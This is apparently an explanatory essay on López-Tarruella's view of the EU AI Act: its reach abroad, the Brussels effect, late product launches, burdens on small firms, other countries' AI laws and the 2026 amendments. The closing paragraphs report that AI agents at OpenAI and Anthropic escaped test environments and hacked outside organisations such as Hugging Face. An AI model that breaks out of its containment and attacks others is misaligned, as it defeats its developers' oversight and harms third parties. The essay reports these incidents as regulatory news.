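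A court judgment in a private dispute can often be enforced abroad, under a treaty or the other country's own law. López-Tarruella pointed out that neither route would be open if the Canadian firm ignored a fine from a Spanish authority, because the fine is an administrative measure, not a court judgment. He took up Dan Svantesson's criticism of the GDPR that when a law covers far more foreign companies than its authorities can pursue, they have to enforce it selectively, which damages the EU's standing abroad.

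The proposal required providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative within it. López-Tarruella thought this useful for supervision but weak for enforcement. The representative was not liable for the provider's breaches, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act allows authorities to hold a representative responsible. A provider could also dismiss its representative once its system had passed the assessment. The proposed fine for having no representative was up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but it would be as hard to collect as any other. The Canadian firm, as a deployer, did not need a representative.

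He therefore looked for measures that an authority could carry out within its own country. The authority could order the company to correct or withdraw the system, and ban it from the national market if the company refused. If neither the Commission nor another member state objected within three months, the ban would become final. For online systems, he argued that authorities should also be able to order internet companies to block access from the EU, and he criticised the proposal for not regulating such blocking properly. An existing EU regulation on product safety mentioned blocking, but only as a last resort against a serious risk.

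De Miguel Asensio also favours blocking, with strict territorial limits. He would allow it even against a provider that had not foreseen the use of its system in Europe, instead of applying the whole Act to that provider. Blocking would suit a chatbot that people in Spain use through a website, but it would do little in the recruitment case, where the company in Valencia never opens the AI system and only receives a list of names from Toronto.

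## Does he expect the AI Act to become a world standard?

A company in Toronto or San Francisco may follow the AI Act everywhere, even though a European authority can rarely collect a fine from it, because making one product is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her definition, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". The EU has openly hoped for this effect, and when the Council approved the Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes that line as self-congratulatory.

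López-Tarruella thinks the effect may occur, but he expects it to be limited and doubts that Europe would gain much from it. He has become less confident since 2023, when he called the effect "very likely". By 2025 he was mostly listing reasons to doubt it.

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. Suppose an American company sells software in Spain and Chile that ranks job applicants. If it builds one version that meets the AI Act and sells it in both countries, that is the de facto effect. If Chile's congress copies the Act, that is the de jure effect. Legislators may copy EU rules because they share the EU's aims, or because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

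López-Tarruella summarises her two reasons for expecting the de facto form from the AI Act. First, a provider that trains its system on European data, or builds it for the European market, has to meet European standards, and training a second version without European data just to avoid them would make little business sense. Second, once the company has paid to make its software reliable enough for Spain, it has no reason to develop a less reliable version for Chile.

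### The 2023 forecast

In 2023 López-Tarruella applied Bradford's five conditions for a Brussels effect to the AI Act and found that it met them all. The European market is so large that few companies can leave it. The EU has authorities that can supervise and punish companies, and it prefers strict rules. Companies can't escape the Act by relocating, as they can with factory-safety rules, because European customers won't go abroad to buy AI. Companies also can't cheaply divide their business by country. He added a factor of his own, the Act's wide territorial reach, which leaves few global companies outside it.

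The last of the five conditions is the most doubtful. He wrote that companies could not feasibly store Europeans' personal data apart from everyone else's, and that designing separate AI systems for Europe would also cost too much. But many websites already treat Europeans separately. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular sites as they appear from different countries. The sites made on average 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain than from countries outside the EU. Only 28% showed a cookie banner in every country, and many others showed one mainly in the EU. This shows that companies often limit EU privacy protections to EU users when they can, but it doesn't refute what he wrote about storage, because changing a web page for each visitor is easier than splitting a company's databases.

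Whether AI can be divided in the same way is in dispute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports two opposing arguments. Christoph argues that it can, because the trained model stays the same everywhere and only the documents change. The American company could then give its Spanish customer a full risk assessment and its Chilean customer almost no documentation. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be too expensive. The job-ranking software probably falls somewhere in between. The Act requires good training data as well as paperwork, and if the company corrects its data for Spain, applicants in Chile will most likely get the corrected system too, though they may never see the documents.

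Even in 2023 he questioned whether the effect was worth having. Supporters argue that European exporters gain when other countries copy rules they already meet. He replied that strict rules first raise costs for Europe's own companies, especially small ones, and that customers then pay higher prices. Bradford thinks the benefits outweigh these costs. López-Tarruella cited a think tank's estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The think tank had used cost data from other researchers, who publicly rejected the calculation.

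He also thought that foreign legislators were unlikely to adopt the same standards, and that exact copies could hurt European exporters. A Spanish company might then have to register its system and appoint a representative in every country where it sold the system. This worry has since proved reasonable, as South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a local representative.

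He also had a democratic objection. He thought the effect could offend Europe's own values if a country adopted EU rules only because its companies demanded them. Bradford's general answer is that the EU "does not need to impose its standards coercively on anyone", since companies extend them voluntarily. This answer works better for the companies than for citizens outside the EU, who may live under its rules without having a vote there. Still, a parliament that gives in to lobbying, as parliaments do on most subjects, has voted for the law. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports a more practical worry from critics, that EU-style rules may not fit the economies of developing countries or their capacity to enforce them.

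López-Tarruella wanted the EU to export its standards by treaty instead. It could put AI provisions into trade agreements, or recognise another country's approval of an AI system if that country raised its standards and supervised its own providers. This would also help with enforcing the Act abroad. The final Act allows part of this, because bodies in a non-EU country can check AI systems for the European market if the EU has an agreement with that country.

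The main AI treaty so far, the Council of Europe's convention, disappointed him. The Council, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. He welcomed its common definition of an AI system, but found its rules minimal and vague and noted that states can leave out the private sector. Schwab and colleagues point out that no country in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped negotiate it. So negotiation, which he considered the more legitimate route, has not yet spread strict rules either.

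### Products that came late to Europe

In 2025, López-Tarruella returned to the subject in a short article on the "claroscuros", or lights and shadows, of the Brussels effect. Gardeñes Santiago (2025), in *Algunas cuestiones de aplicabilidad territorial del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*, contrasted the article's caution with the rather "triumphalist" tone of earlier writing and found its arguments convincing. But he was introducing the article as coordinator of the journal's forum and didn't test its arguments against Bradford's.

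Bradford holds that the European market is too large and rich for technology companies to do without. López-Tarruella answered with examples of products that companies had kept out of Europe. In December 2024 OpenAI launched Sora, which makes videos from text, but not in the EU. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was also missing, and Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama had been missing until shortly before he wrote. The companies complained that European rules were unpredictable. He thought they could afford to comply but feared the fines, which under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

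Most of these products arrived soon afterwards. OpenAI opened Sora to users in the EU at the end of February 2025, and Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about a month later. Llama is a partial exception. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that still denied companies based in the EU the rights to the image-reading models.

The AI Act was probably a minor cause of the delays. None of its duties applied before 2 February 2025, so OpenAI could not have broken it by launching Sora in December. OpenAI had also left out Britain and Switzerland, where the Act isn't in force. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, and Meta was in a dispute over the use of personal data for training. López-Tarruella acknowledged that the companies' complaints weren't only about the AI Act. The maximum fine of 7% also applies only to banned practices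 such as social scoring, and the limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3%.

The later launches favour Bradford on the size of the market, since the companies mostly postponed Europe and didn't abandon it. But they don't prove a Brussels effect, which would require the companies to apply European rules outside Europe. López-Tarruella was also right that delay does harm, because even a few months is a long time for a company whose foreign competitors already have the tool. In 2023 he had expected strict rules to raise prices for Europeans, and he now added that they might go without the newest technology.

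He saw that European companies could fill the gap, but he thought they would struggle because some of the Act's requirements are hard to interpret and therefore expensive to meet.

### Strict rules, and small companies

He also pointed out that the Act is strict only about banned practices, high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. A company that makes an ordinary chatbot can therefore comply with the Act and still break a stricter law elsewhere, so it has no reason to treat the European rules as its global standard.

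This limits Bradford's argument but doesn't refute it, because her argument never depended on every rule being strict. But the point holds even for the most powerful models. A 2025 California law on these models requires developers to deal with "catastrophic risk" and report "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither category has a direct counterpart in EU law, so a company that complies with EU rules still has more to do in California.

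López-Tarruella also criticised the Act for applying equally to companies of all sizes. He compared it with the Digital Markets Act, whose duties apply to only a handful of very large companies, and with the Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

That criticism was too sweeping. From the start, the AI Act gave small companies priority access to test programmes, lower fees for assessing their systems and simpler technical documentation. The smallest could also use a simplified quality management system. For most companies, the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breaks the main rules for high-risk systems can be fined at most €60,000, which is 3% of its turnover, rather than €15 million.

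Yet these concessions mostly change how a small company complies, and his point still holds with that qualification. A start-up that sells job-ranking software has the same main duties as a large provider, because a biased program can reject thousands of applicants whatever the size of the company that made it.

### What other countries have done

He concluded that the de jure effect was, for now, "very limited". He observed that nearly every jurisdiction seemed to share the EU's idea of classifying AI by risk, but that the technologically advanced countries had mostly chosen voluntary measures for particular sectors and were waiting to see how the technology developed. He treated China as a special case, with binding rules that drew on European law but gave priority to state control.

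| Country | His account in 2025 | Other and later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guidelines, with a bill to follow in 2025 | Passed an AI law in May 2025, without penalties for companies |
| Canada | A voluntary code and a pending bill | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| United States | A presidential order for federal agencies and a Californian law for state agencies | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025; California passed its law on powerful models that September |
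| Brazil | A binding bill in progress | The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house |
| South Korea | Not discussed | Passed a binding law in December 2024, in force since January 2026 |

Japan and Canada fit his account well. South Korea is the clearest exception. Its law covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring and lending, much like the EU's high-risk category, although the maximum fine is under €20,000. The Korean parliament passed the law around the time he was finishing the article, so his omission of it is understandable. He also omitted Colorado, which had adopted a binding law on high-risk systems in May 2024 and later postponed it.

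Latin America offers more support for a de jure effect. He found binding bills only in Brazil and Colombia, while Privacy Laws & Business reports that Chile is copying the Act to a significant extent.

In the broadest recent check, Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. This is close to what López-Tarruella had described, in which rules cover similar subjects everywhere but have little legal force. However, the study leaves out the United States and China and barely covers narrower systems such as job-ranking software.

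He worried that the gap between binding European law and voluntary rules elsewhere would harm Europe in two ways. One was that European companies that could afford it might move their AI development abroad. In support, he cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that almost 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. Those departures can't be due to the AI Act, which the Commission only proposed in 2021. A company that moves to California also still has to comply if it sells in Spain, as he had argued in 2023.

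The other danger was that new technology would make a binding law outdated sooner than it would voluntary guidance. He gives a strong example: the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared.

### Why he still supports the Act

López-Tarruella wrote that innovation can't be promoted regardless of the consequences, and that the need to protect health, safety and fundamental rights justified the Act. He never concluded that the EU should have left AI to voluntary rules, but he wanted the Act to be efficient, providing this protection with as little hindrance as possible to innovation and the freedom to do business.

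The applicant in Valencia shows why voluntary rules may not be enough. If a biased program puts her at the bottom of a list, she probably won't find out, so she can't complain or take her business elsewhere. The recruitment firm is the program's customer, and it may not notice the bias either.

He also agreed with the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero that Europe depends on foreign companies for AI and can now protect its interests only through binding law. On this view, the Act can succeed without any Brussels effect. It would protect the applicant in Valencia even if no other country copied it, as long as companies obeyed it in Europe.

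He thought some measures in the Act could make compliance easier, particularly for small companies. Codes of practice and Commission guidelines would explain what vague duties mean. Regulatory sandboxes would let companies test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it, and Spain had already set one up by decree in November 2023. He also expected the Commission to clarify and update the Act through secondary legislation, which is quicker to pass than a new law.

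The results so far are uneven. The code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines on the duty to label artificial content, and there is a voluntary code on marking it. But the EU has given member states an extra year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes. It has also removed some of the Commission's powers to pass secondary legislation and relies more on guidance.

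### Delays and the first enforcement

The EU has since conceded part of his argument about costs. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". It attributes this more to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities than to the duties themselves. This is close to López-Tarruella's complaint that companies could not tell what the Act required of them.

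The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It delayed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. As a result, South Korea's rules on comparable systems are in force before the EU's, although South Korea legislated later.

Several changes help smaller companies. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies may now use the simplified quality management system, which had been open only to the very smallest. Companies that have just outgrown the "small and medium-sized" category also get simpler documentation and the lower limit on fines. The EU also softened the duty to train staff. Employers must support their employees' understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee a particular level.

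The Act became stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers providers whose systems can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. This update partly addresses his worry that the law would become outdated, but it took effect more than two years after the Act came into force, when "nudification" apps were already widespread.

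Enforcement against the largest developers has barely begun. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of those powers in October. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked other organisations, among them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the agents had harmed any organisation in the EU.

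Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The case is legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If the exemption applies, the EU will have little control over how American companies test their models before release, even if those companies want to sell in Europe.
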